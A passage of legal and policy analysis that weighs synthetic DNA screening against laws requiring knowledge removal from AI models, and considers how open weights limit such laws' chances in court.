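Screening purchases of synthetic DNA is the strongest alternative for biology because it restricts no one's speech. An attacker who has learned how to alter a virus may still have to buy genetic material, and the supplier can check the sequence and the customer. A judge would reasonably ask why Congress had not extended the November screening policy beyond federally funded buyers before restricting what models may learn. The government could answer that screening does nothing about nerve agents, cyberattacks or an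 attacker who already has the virus. That answer supports an order limited to those dangers, but not one covering all of virology.

Developers lose control of a model once its weights are out, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so most of these alternatives fail for open-weight models. The government's case for removal is therefore strongest just before a developer publishes the weights. Even then, federal regulation has only a narrow path, according to Thorlin (2026) in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*. A removal law would be more likely to survive in court if it let developers choose between removing the listed knowledge and keeping the weights private with safeguards.
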